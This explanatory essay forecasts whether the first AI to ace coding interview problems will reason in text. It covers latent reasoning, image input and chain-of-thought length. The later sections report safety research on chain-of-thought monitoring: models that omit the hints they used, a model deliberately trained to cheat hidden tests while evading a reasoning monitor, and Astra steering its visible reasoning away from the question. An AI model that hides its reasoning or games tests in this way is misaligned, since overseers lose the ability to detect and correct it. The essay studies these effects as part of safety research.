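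Their design removes this restriction. The model still picks and writes a token, but the next pass receives the last layer's vector as well. This adds less than 1% to the computation in each pass.

The model's output would still look like ordinary English to a reader, but information could now travel from pass to pass without going through the words. In a model of GPT-3's size, that path would exceed the limit in Roger's market after 250 tokens, so the system would not count as primarily using text.

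### Why developers kept using text

Vectors carry much more information than text, but AI companies seem to have stayed with text mainly because reasoning in vectors makes training slower. When a model trains on existing text, all the tokens are available in advance, so it can process every position at once. If each position also needs the vector from the position before it, the model has to process the text in order. A 4,000-token solution then takes 4,000 sequential steps instead of one large parallel run.

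*AI 2027* guesses that this drawback is why the leading companies had not adopted the idea by spring 2025. It forecasts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027, partly because reinforcement learning will make up more of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model already has to write its answers one token at a time, so there is less parallelism to lose.

Wang and colleagues found a way to train with less compute. They do most of the training, for example the first three-quarters, in the ordinary way. Then, on some of the text, they run the model once over all positions, shift the resulting vectors one place to the right, and feed them back in for a second run. A small share of the text gets a third run. Each run still handles every position at once, and after three runs the vectors hardly change. Their model of one billion parameters performed about as well as an ordinary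 one trained on 1.5 times as much text. This weakens the objection about compute, but leading models are far larger, and earlier methods that worked on small models have not yet carried over to large ones.

Text has other advantages that a more efficient training method wouldn't remove. Models can learn from the enormous amount of written reasoning on the internet, but there is no comparable collection of vector reasoning. The answer also has to be text, especially in a coding interview, so a model that reasoned in vectors far removed from language would have to translate its reasoning. Keeping the vectors closer to language would make translation easier but reduce the benefit of using them.

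Readable reasoning is also useful to customers. A commenter on *13 Arguments* quotes the blogger nostalgebraist, who switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task. The model wasn't smarter, but seeing its reasoning made it easier to write good prompts. Developers also use the reasoning to find out why a model has ignored an instruction.

Comparisons with human thought have done little to settle the question. Some people report having no inner monologue and think well, which suggests that words aren't essential. But most people find it helpful to write things down when a problem gets long.

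Readers of Roger's original post disagreed about text for practical reasons. One expected at least 90% of professionally useful AI systems to keep nothing between steps except human-readable files, because engineers can't make a system reliable if they can't inspect what it remembers. Roger gave only a 5% chance that the first AGIs would be limited this strictly. Another commenter was pessimistic, and expected training for performance to make the intermediate text harder to interpret, even if it still looked like text.

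A later objection, from some commenters on *13 Arguments*, is that useful AI workers will need continual learning, meaning that they keep updating their parameters while they work. Those updates could carry ideas from one day to the next in a form that nobody can read, even if every chain of thought is in plain English. The post's author replied that a model would still need to write out any reasoning too long for a single pass, wherever it had learned the relevant facts. That seems right for a single interview problem, which leaves little time for learning on the job.

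### Why Roger wanted to know

Roger launched his markets on 2 October 2023 with *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. He wanted to know which kinds of safety research were worth doing. Monitoring an AI's thoughts and studying steganography both depend largely on those thoughts being in text. If the first powerful systems think in some other form, researchers who study the insides of today's language models should check that their findings also apply to those systems.

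*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitoring, in which a second AI system reads the model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one, or look at it more closely. Roger's argument about the limit on a single pass applies here too. If a harmful plan takes more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write part of it down, where the monitor might see it. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring isn't a complete solution, since a chain of thought leaves out some of the model's reasoning and may drift away from natural language.

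*13 Arguments* considers it unlikely that these benefits would keep companies using text for long if a much more capable alternative were available. One commenter expects every company to adopt such an alternative as soon as its obvious side effects are under control. Another argues that readable reasoning is worth a real loss of ability, and that people should resist the switch away from text even if it is the default outcome.

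### The odds

Roger set up three markets with the same definition of "primarily use text" but different milestones. The easiest milestone is the coding one, on Manifold. The next, in Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*, is a system that can pass for human in a long conversation with expert judges. The hardest, in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text*, is a system that lets AI companies achieve in 10 days what would have taken 300 days with only the AI of 2020.

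| The first AI to… | Chance that it primarily uses text | Traders | Play money traded | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve 90% of APPS interview problems | 83% | 2 | 66 | 30 October 2025 |
| Pass the Turing test | 65% | 5 | 44 | 2 November 2025 |
| Speed up AI progress thirtyfold | 47% | 10 | 208 | 18 December 2025 |

The 83% is the opinion of two people, so it is weak evidence. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units of play money, about three times the total traded in all three markets. Any one of those users could have moved the price a long way. They also have little reason to trade, because the market can stay open until 2100. Someone sure the answer is yes would have to tie up 83 units to gain 17, without knowing when they would be paid.

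The order of the three numbers makes more sense than the numbers themselves, because a later milestone gives developers more time to replace text with something else. In December 2025, the seven traders in Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* ("SOTA" means state-of-the-art) put the chance of that happening at 5% by the start of 2026, 38% by the start of 2027, 54% by the start of 2028 and 87% by the start of 2030.

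If the first system to reach the interview mark appeared in 2025, these figures would imply at least a 95% chance that it had no latent reasoning. The gap between 95% and 83% could reflect doubt about the date, or the risk that the system solved the problems without thinking for long enough. If the thirtyfold speed-up came at the start of 2028, the same calculation would give 46%, close to the market's 47%. The match is partly luck, since so few people traded.

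Another difficulty with the Turing test is that a chat message may be only a few dozen tokens long, so a system that replied without thinking first would fail the long-thoughts condition.

Other forecasts point the same way, and some have more participants:

- Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had a median of 19 June 2027 in August 2025, from 13 forecasters. It later moved to 11 October 2027.
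- Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM*, about when the best model will reason in vectors, stood at 39% for the start of 2027 and 65% for the start of 2029 in April 2026, with 16 traders.
- Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese* gave a 70% chance by the end of 2030 in February 2026, with 22 traders.

A leading model could count as a latent reasoner in some of these markets and still primarily use text in Roger's, so the 70% doesn't imply that text has a 30% chance of surviving the decade. The 2030 market will probably also resolve yes if a model's written reasoning becomes unintelligible, or if it reasons in a mixture of words and pictures. Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space* requires only one extra pass through the model without a token in between, while Roger's limit would allow a model of GPT-3's size about 250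 such passes.

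## Does the ability to read images help with coding problems?

Many people who ask whether a text-only system will come first mean a model that accepts only text, however it reasons. Such a model is at a disadvantage only if reading images raises scores on APPS.

The ability to read images can't help directly with the APPS problems. They contain no images, so a model that can read images receives exactly the same problem as one that can't. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped problems that relied on figures. Some formulas appeared as pictures on the websites, and they used MathPix, a service that recognises mathematical notation, to convert these into LaTeX, a way of typing formulas as text.

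The excluded problems were probably a minority. *MMCode* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) collected problems from ten programming websites, including Codeforces, Kattis and LeetCode, and found images in 18.8% of them. Some of those images were only decoration, such as photographs and comics.

Roger's rule allows tools, so the ability to read images could still help in one indirect way. A system could plot the points in a geometry problem and look at the plot. Nobody seems to have measured whether this helps on interview problems.

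### Does training on images improve text coding?

Training on images might still help if it taught a model something about shapes, grids or networks that it could use on written problems. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) appears to test this, because it gives GPT-4's scores with and without vision:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, easy | 31 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 12 of 41 |
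| LeetCode, medium | 21 of 80 | 21 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| LeetCode, hard | 3 of 45 | 3 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Codeforces rating | 392 | 392 | 260 |

The two GPT-4 columns are identical, but the comparison can't show what image training did to the model's coding. "Without vision" means that OpenAI withheld the images, not that it trained a separate model on text alone.

The two columns may come from a single run. For exam questions that required a written answer, OpenAI described any images in words, ran GPT-4 once and used the score in both columns. It probably did the same for the coding problems, which aren't multiple choice. On some exams with multiple-choice questions, the two versions received different inputs and their scores differed. Vision raised GPT-4's score on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, from 157 to 163, but lowered its score on the AMC 10 mathematics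 contest from 36 to 30.

MMCode has a slightly better comparison. Li and colleagues removed the images from 263 problems and gave the remaining text to GPT-4 and to GPT-4V, the version that accepts images. GPT-4 solved 17.9% and GPT-4V solved 18.3%, a difference of one problem. With a sample this small, the test could easily miss an effect of a few percentage points in either direction. GPT-4 may also have had some training on images, since OpenAI's report describes it as multimodal.

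A proper test would train two models on the same text, add images to the training of only one, and compare them on text-only coding problems. No such comparison from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Comparing a company's text-only model with its multimodal one wouldn't isolate the effect of the images if the models also differed in size, age or the amount of code in their training data.

Some evidence hints that coding skill comes mostly from text and code. *VisCodex*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, gave a model that reads images stronger programming skills by merging a text-based coding model into it. The method takes the parameter changes that training on code made to one model and adds them to the other. There would be less need for this if learning from images greatly improved coding by itself.

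Learning to read images can also make a model worse at programming, an example of what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Li and colleagues suggest this may have happened to the open multimodal models they tested, which solved only about 1% of the MMCode problems. The developers of a large model can presumably avoid most of this loss by continuing to train on code, so the overall effect on a leading model is probably small, but it isn't clear whether it is positive or negative.

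### Problems that come with pictures

Image input should matter more when a problem includes a picture, but how much it matters depends on whether the text already contains the same information. MMCode has 3,548 problems with 6,620 images, and a program must pass every hidden test. In one problem, King Arthur has to clear sticks from a square table by sliding them one at a time straight towards his edge, without letting any stick touch another. A picture shows a stick sliding off, which makes the problem easier to imagine, but it adds nothing a program needs because the text gives the table's coordinates and explains the movement.

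Another problem does need its picture. It asks for a grid of numbers on which a faulty algorithm for finding the best route gives an answer that is wrong by a given amount, and the algorithm appears only in an image. But the image contains pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, so someone could type it out.

GPT-4V solved 19.4% of the MMCode test problems when given the images and 18.3% without them. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the images contain critical information, but the difference is only about three problems. On problems with pseudocode images, where reading the picture ought to help, GPT-4V's score fell from 50% to 40% when it was given the images. There seem to have been only ten such problems, so the drop amounts to one problem. Contamination may also have affected the scores.

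Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *HumanEval-V*, a test of 253 coding tasks that can't be solved without the diagram that comes with each one. They took ideas from programming problems with images, then designed new tasks and drew new diagrams. Besides the diagram, each task gives only the first line of a function and very brief instructions. In one task, the diagram uses grids of numbers and arrows to show a transformation, and the model has to work out the rule and write a function that applies it to new inputs.

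The programming is meant to be easy, at about the level of HumanEval. But when Zhang and colleagues withheld the diagrams, none of the five leading commercial models they tried solved any of the tasks. With the diagrams, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.8% with one answer per task, and o1 solved 40.6%. Even with long reasoning, o1 often failed to identify the rule in the diagram.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when it could see which tests its program had failed, reaching 55.3% after four rounds of corrections. In about 90% of the tasks that models fixed this way, they improved because they better understood the diagram and the task. Roger's rule wouldn't allow this kind of help.

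Some faults in real software are also hard to describe without a picture. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) collects 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, including tools for drawing maps, diagrams and web pages. In a typical case, a program that colours code for readability gives some words the wrong colour, which wouldn't show if the screenshot were typed out as text. Other tasks include recordings of what goes wrong when a user drags an object or zooms in. The team judged that 83.5% of the tasks with images in their descriptions couldn't feasibly be solved without the images.

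The best system in 2024 solved 12.2% of the test tasks. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 59.0%, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Multimodal*, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 59.4%, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multimodal*. Anthropic produced the second figure with its own testing software. SWE-bench also now lists 480 test tasks instead of the original 517, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for this change to explain. No 2026 scores have been found for MMCode or HumanEval-V, so progress on contest pictures and diagrams is harder to judge.

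Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on the mostly text-based SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, according to Vals AI, a company that tests models. That is about 38 points higher than its score on the visual tasks, but images probably account for only part of the gap. SWE-bench Verified uses Python instead of JavaScript, and the two scores come from different testing software. The model may also have scored higher on SWE-bench Verified because it had memorized the original fixes.

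### Can a description replace the picture?

A text-only model could still solve a visual problem if someone described the picture for it. The three benchmarks give different impressions of how well this would work:

| Benchmark | Without the picture | With the picture | With a description instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCode | 18.3% (GPT-4V) | 19.4% (GPT-4V) | 19.0% (GPT-4, description by a model) |
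| HumanEval-V | 0% (GPT-4o) | 40.5% (GPT-4o, up to three answers) | 96.5% (GPT-4o, up to three answers, description by a person) |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, development tasks | 13.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 16.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Not tested |

A description removed most of the difference on MMCode, but that difference was small, so HumanEval-V is more informative. When GPT-4o wrote its own description of each diagram and then programmed from it, at least one of three answers was correct on 40.5% of the tasks. This rose to 96.5% when people wrote the descriptions, so GPT-4o could write the programs when it had a good description of what they had to do.

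But the people's descriptions also included the pattern that the programmer was supposed to discover. In a task about a transformation, working out the pattern is most of the difficulty, so the 96.5% doesn't show that a text-only model could solve the task from a plain list of numbers and arrows.

GPT-4o's own descriptions failed at this stage. Zhang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o grade them against the human descriptions on a scale from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's descriptions averaged 2.8 for identifying basic elements but only 1.6 for understanding how the elements fitted together. These grades are a rough guide at best, because they barely differed between solved and unsolved tasks.

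Whether images help a model fix software faults depends on what they show. In experiments on the development tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 23.1% of tasks whose images contained mainly text, with or without the images. On tasks with other kinds of image, it solved 13.0% with the images and 8.7% without them. Colours and page layouts can also be described in text, but someone has to notice which detail matters.

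Reading images can also help a model check its work. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for building a web page and taking screenshots of it, and the model used them on 38.3% of the development tasks. Among runs that did not hit their cost limit, 19.6% of its submissions were correct with the images and tools, compared with 10.4% without either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not benefit in the same way. Screenshots would not help with an APPS problem, because the program's output is text.

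### Which programming tasks need image input?

Image input matters most when a task depends on appearance or on a spatial pattern that nobody has described. Such tasks include correcting a page layout, copying a design or working out a rule from a diagram. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of programming tasks that involve images, similarly calls HumanEval-V's diagrams indispensable but many of MMCode's pictures supplementary.

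Most written programming questions don't need a picture. *StackOverflowVQA* (2024) found that 1.9% of the questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, had images and at least one answer (451,394 of 23.5 million). The image was necessary in 63 of a sample of 100 of these, which suggests that about 1.2% of all questions on the site had an answer and needed an image. The share of all questions that need an image is somewhat higher, because unanswered questions can need one too.

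Even some necessary images are pictures of text. *Understanding the Role of Images on Stack Overflow* (2023) judged 68% of the images it studied to be essential, but almost 93% contained text. Many were screenshots of code or error messages, which the asker could have pasted as text. These figures cover only one website, and people who design web pages or games surely need images more often.

A live coding interview may need image input more often than APPS does, because an interviewer at a whiteboard can draw a tree instead of describing it. But a multimodal model has no direct advantage on an interview-style test that presents each problem in text and grades each program by its printed output. A developer could leave out image training, use that computing power for code and reasoning, and lose little or nothing on the test.

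A text-only system could therefore be the first to reach 90% even if most leading models accept images. The first system might equally be multimodal, simply because its developer wanted one model for many purposes.

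## Do the systems that solve these problems reason in text?

Every strong candidate for the first system to score above 90% writes out its reasoning, so the first system reasoned in text in the everyday sense. Roger's definition also requires long thoughts, and the main doubt is how many tokens these systems write for a medium-difficulty coding problem. It is harder to say whether the first system accepted only text, because the candidates released between December 2024 and April 2025 differ on that.

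### The candidates

| System | Release | Input at release | Chain of thought | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Text | Yes, users see a summary | Undisclosed |
| o1 | December 2024 | Text and images | Yes, users see a summary | Undisclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Text | Yes, users see all of it | 61 layers; 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion |
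| o3-mini | January 2025 | Text | Yes, users see a summary | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Text, images, audio and video | Yes | Depth undisclosed |
| o3 | April 2025 | Text and images | Yes, users see a summary | Undisclosed |

OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning, but this doesn't matter for Roger's market. The Manifold criteria require text that some people could understand, and OpenAI's staff can read the full reasoning.

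The earliest model, o1-preview, probably wasn't good enough. OpenAI gave it a Codeforces rating of 1,258, and by the Elo formula a contestant with that rating would solve only about 44% of problems rated 1,300. The full o1 is a more serious candidate, and R1 was about as strong. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 65.9% of LiveCodeBench problems and had a Codeforces rating of 2,029, while o1 solved 63.4% and had a rating of 2,061.

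DeepSeek also split R1's LiveCodeBench score by difficulty. R1 solved all of the easy problems, 83.5% of the medium ones and 34.4% of the hard ones. These figures are averages over several attempts at each problem. The problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, and the training data of R1's base model ended in July 2024, so memorization probably contributed little to these scores.

R1 therefore fell somewhat short of 90% on new medium problems when it couldn't run its code. DeepSeek says R1 could not use tools, so someone would have had to write software that ran its programs and returned the errors. With that software, R1 could plausibly have solved 90% of the sound interview problems in APPS, partly because they are old and it may have seen them in training.

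A difference of a few points could therefore decide whether the first system to pass accepted only text. If o1 passed, the first system also accepted images. If o1 fell just short and R1 or o3-mini passed, the first system accepted only text. If none of these passed and Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3 was the first to do so, the first system accepted images as well.

### How long does DeepSeek-R1 think?

R1 is the only one of these candidates whose depth is public, so it is the only one for which anyone can work out Roger's numbers. At four serial operations per layer, each token takes

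$$61\times 4=244$$

operations. That is about 410 times below the limit of 100,000, so R1 easily meets the text bottleneck. To meet the long-thoughts condition, it has to write

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{244}\approx 4{,}100\text{ tokens.}$$

Roger's count of four matrix multiplications per layer applies to "classic" layers. R1's layers differ slightly because they use multi-head latent attention (unrelated to latent reasoning), which compresses the information the model stores about each token. The compression adds matrix multiplications, and so does the router that chooses which parts of the network process each token. If these additions bring the count to six per layer, R1 needs only about 2,700 tokens.

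DeepSeek has published the length of R1's reasoning on mathematics contests from 2024, and gives a very easy sum for comparison:

| Task | Thinking tokens | Serial operations | Long thoughts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | Under 100 | Under 24,400 | No |
| Simple contest problems | Under 7,000 | Under 1.7 million | Depends on the problem |
| Average contest problem | 8,793 | 2.1 million | Yes |
| Hardest contest problems | Over 18,000 | Over 4.4 million | Yes |

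I found no similar count for R1's answers to easy, medium and hard coding problems. But R1 solved a smaller share of the mathematics problems (61.8%) than of the medium coding problems, and it writes less when a problem is easier, so it probably writes fewer than 8,793 tokens for a typical interview problem. Its average could be fairly close to 4,100.

If the average is close, the way Roger applies his rule could decide the result. Suppose R1 writes 2,000 tokens for three-quarters of the problems and 12,000 for the rest. The average is

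$$0.75\times 2{,}000+0.25\times 12{,}000=4{,}500\text{ tokens,}$$

which is enough, although three-quarters of the answers are too short on their own.

Running code would help R1 meet the condition. When a system tests a program, reads the error and tries again, it adds tokens that depend on the earlier ones, so the longest chain grows with every round. If R1 had to run code to reach 90%, it would also reason for longer than the plain model does.

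The other developers' models may need fewer tokens. A model with 80 layers would reach a million operations after 3,125 tokens, and one with 120 layers after 2,083. OpenAI doesn't disclose the depth of its models, but it tells paying developers how many hidden reasoning tokens each answer used. Someone could use those counts to measure the length of o1's or o3's reasoning on APPS.

If the first system was one of these six, the market would probably resolve Yes. An ordinary reasoning model is very unlikely to break the text bottleneck, so most of the risk comes from short answers. For example, o3-mini at its low-effort setting might solve many interview problems in one or two thousand tokens, which is probably too few.

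### Reasoning in vectors

Researchers have built several systems that do more of their thinking without words. None of the published ones programmed nearly as well as the reasoning models.

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") passes vectors from one step to the next. Hao and colleagues introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), and trained a small GPT-2 model in stages:

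1. The model learns from problems with written, step-by-step solutions.
2. The researchers delete the first written step and give the model one or two latent steps in its place.
3. They delete more of the written steps, adding latent steps each time, until the model does most or all of its reasoning in vectors.
4. After training, the model takes a fixed number of latent steps and then writes its answer in words.

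Coconut solved 34.1% of school mathematics problems, while the same model solved 42.9% with a written chain of thought and 16.5% with neither method. On a logic test that required planning, Coconut scored 97.0% and written reasoning scored 77.5%. Hao and colleagues think Coconut did better there because one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, while a written chain can follow only one. They did not test Coconut on programming.

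Coconut used at most six latent steps in these tests. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, or about 48 serial operations per step, so the latent reasoning took at most about 6 × 48 = 288 serial operations, fewer than a single forward pass of GPT-3. By Roger's measure, this well-known example of latent reasoning is far below the limit.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, do the extra work inside each forward pass. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers read the input, a block of four layers runs again and again on its own output, and two final layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. With 32 repeats, the model's depth is

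$$2+4\times 32+2=132\text{ layers,}$$

or 528 serial operations per token. The block would have to run about 6,250 times before a single pass reached 100,000. The model solved about 23% of HumanEval's short programming problems, which was good for a general model of its size and training but far below the leading models of the time.

### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model doesn't write from left to right. It works on a whole stretch of text at once:

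1. It begins with a stretch of noise or blanks.
2. It predicts all the missing or damaged tokens together.
3. It keeps the more certain predictions, or adjusts the whole draft, and predicts again.
4. After a limited number of rounds, the draft is the answer.

This is fast, because a few dozen rounds can produce hundreds of tokens. Mercury, from the company Inception Labs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion can both write more than 1,000 tokens a second. Their developers reported these coding scores in 2025, with R1 for comparison:

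| System | How it works | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Coder Small | Text diffusion | 90.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini Diffusion | Text diffusion | 89.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Written chain of thought | Not reported | 65.9% |

The LiveCodeBench scores come from different sets of problems, so small differences mean little. But R1's score is more than twice as high as either diffusion model's, while on HumanEval the diffusion models score close to good ordinary ones. That fits the idea that diffusion can produce short, familiar programs quickly but that a long chain of thought helps with harder problems.

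A text diffusion model with 50 layers and 100 rounds does 20,000 serial operations. Under Roger's rules, it would therefore pass the text bottleneck but fall far short of long thoughts, like an image model that takes few steps. It could reach long thoughts by writing a long chain of thought one stretch at a time, and it would then count as primarily using text.

### Does any frontier model use latent reasoning?

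GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the closest known case. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the technique was recurrent depth, and the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development.

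OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the report by comparing the depth of the company's models with GPT-4's, and Hashim points out that he did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Raschka still calls the details of the architecture rumours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how Astra also writes a chain of thought, so any loops supplement its written reasoning rather than replace it. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, a model twice as deep would do 960 operations per token, about 1% of Roger's limit if no information bypasses the text.

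The change could still matter for long thoughts. A model that does 960 operations per token needs only about 1,040 tokens to reach a million operations, but a model that does more thinking in each pass also has less need to write out its reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics with no chain of thought, its time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

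An interview problem might take a person about that long. If Astra's ability carries over from mathematics to programming, it could solve many interview problems with little or no written reasoning. An answer of 500 tokens would take 480,000 operations, and the system would fail the long-thoughts condition.

This affects Roger's market only if he counts the first system that someone has *shown* to reach 90%. Models from 2025 were probably good enough, but nobody has published a run that proves it. If the first convincing run uses a model like Astra, a No is more likely than it would have been with o1 or o3.

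It is not clear how much of Astra's improvement comes from its architecture. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak said Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor because the models were more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Korbak co-authored, partly supported his explanation. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when they are better at predicting text, but that some architectural changes also improve this kind of reasoning.

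### Can people read what the models write?

Under Roger's rules, readable text counts even if it is unfaithful, but people who want to use the text to supervise a model need it to be faithful too.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) set out the case for reading models' reasoning. Its authors, who include Roger, come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several research groups. Its title describes this opportunity as "fragile". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) says the opportunity could disappear if developers change what they reward in reinforcement learning or adopt latent reasoning.

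DeepSeek tested directly whether a reward can keep a model reasoning in one language. It took a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's answers and trained it with and without a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but the mixing stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, while coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

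The loss was small, so it is weak evidence that mixing languages helps with programming. But the results show that reinforcement learning for correct answers can make reasoning harder to read, and that a simple reward can prevent at least language mixing.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published passages from the reasoning of o3, one of the most likely candidates, in which it repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that don't fit their normal meanings. Most of its reasoning was still intelligible. Roger's rule doesn't specify how many unclear passages a system may have, so o3 would probably pass unless such language were common in its answers to coding problems.

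Later models often drop small words in their reasoning. The Astra system card prints some of GPT-5.5's reasoning, including "Need solve" and "We need answer multiple choice". In the same example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote almost nothing but a calculation. These are not typical samples, because OpenAI had told the models to alternate between capital and small letters. Clipped English is still easy to follow, but it makes the long-thoughts condition harder to meet because the model uses fewer tokens to say the same thing.

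### What happens when developers shorten the reasoning?

Developers have a good reason to shorten chains of thought, since every token costs money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what this does to the text. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give correct answers with less reasoning, and had another model grade the results on two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person could understand the text, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The overall score is the geometric mean:

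$$\sqrt{\text{legibility}\times\text{coverage}}$$

A perfectly clear chain of thought that leaves out some steps might get 4 for legibility and 3 for coverage, or 3.46 overall.

On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 rounds of training and to 3.48 after 200. It fell less on the other two tests, from 3.87 to 3.63 on contest mathematics and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad set of exam questions. The shortened reasoning was still mostly clear and complete, at least by the grading model's scores, but stronger compression could make it less so.

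Anwar and colleagues then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative again. For each question, the model writes $n$ chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward compares how probable each output is after its own chain of thought with how probable it is, on average, after all the chains in the group:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

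Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model assigns to output $i$ after chain $k$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of output $i$. Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after the other. The average is 50%, so the logarithm is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both chains, the logarithm would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the output.

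The method also penalises changes in how the model gets from a given chain of thought to an output. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. On the science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. Developers may therefore be able to keep reasoning both fairly short and informative, though the result comes from one open model and the loss was modest.

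### Does the text show how the model got its answer?

Tests of faithfulness usually give a model a hint and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it pointed to, R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%.

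These tests probably make models look less faithful than they are on hard problems. A model can follow a hint in a single pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. When a task needs many steps, the model has to do some of the work in writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites earlier experiments in which models revealed their reasoning because they needed to write it out. Interview problems fall somewhere in between. R1 in early 2025 probably needed written reasoning for many of them, while Astra may need it for few.

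A model's chain of thought can be readable and still leave out that its program cheats. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on simple Python problems to pass the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a second model that read its reasoning. They chose a version whose programs often failed the hidden tests. The second model caught only 1.4% of the programs that had passed the visible tests by cheating. After the small model was trained with the reward for informative reasoning, the second model caught 37.4% of such programs and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others.

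The researchers had deliberately produced a model that concealed its cheating, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how often ordinary models do this. But the model reasoned in words throughout, and it would have met Roger's text bottleneck criterion before and after the repair.

Written reasoning is still useful to a reader, even when it is incomplete. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. However, Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026), as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

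One reason is that newer models have more control over what they write. OpenAI gave its models ordinary test questions with an added instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in plain English, wrote nothing about the question, and then gave the right answer.

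Astra could do this because the question only required it to remember a name. When a task needed written working, the working was visible, and OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide longer reasoning inside unrelated text. So if a coding problem is hard enough to need notes, readers can still expect the model's text to show at least part of its method.
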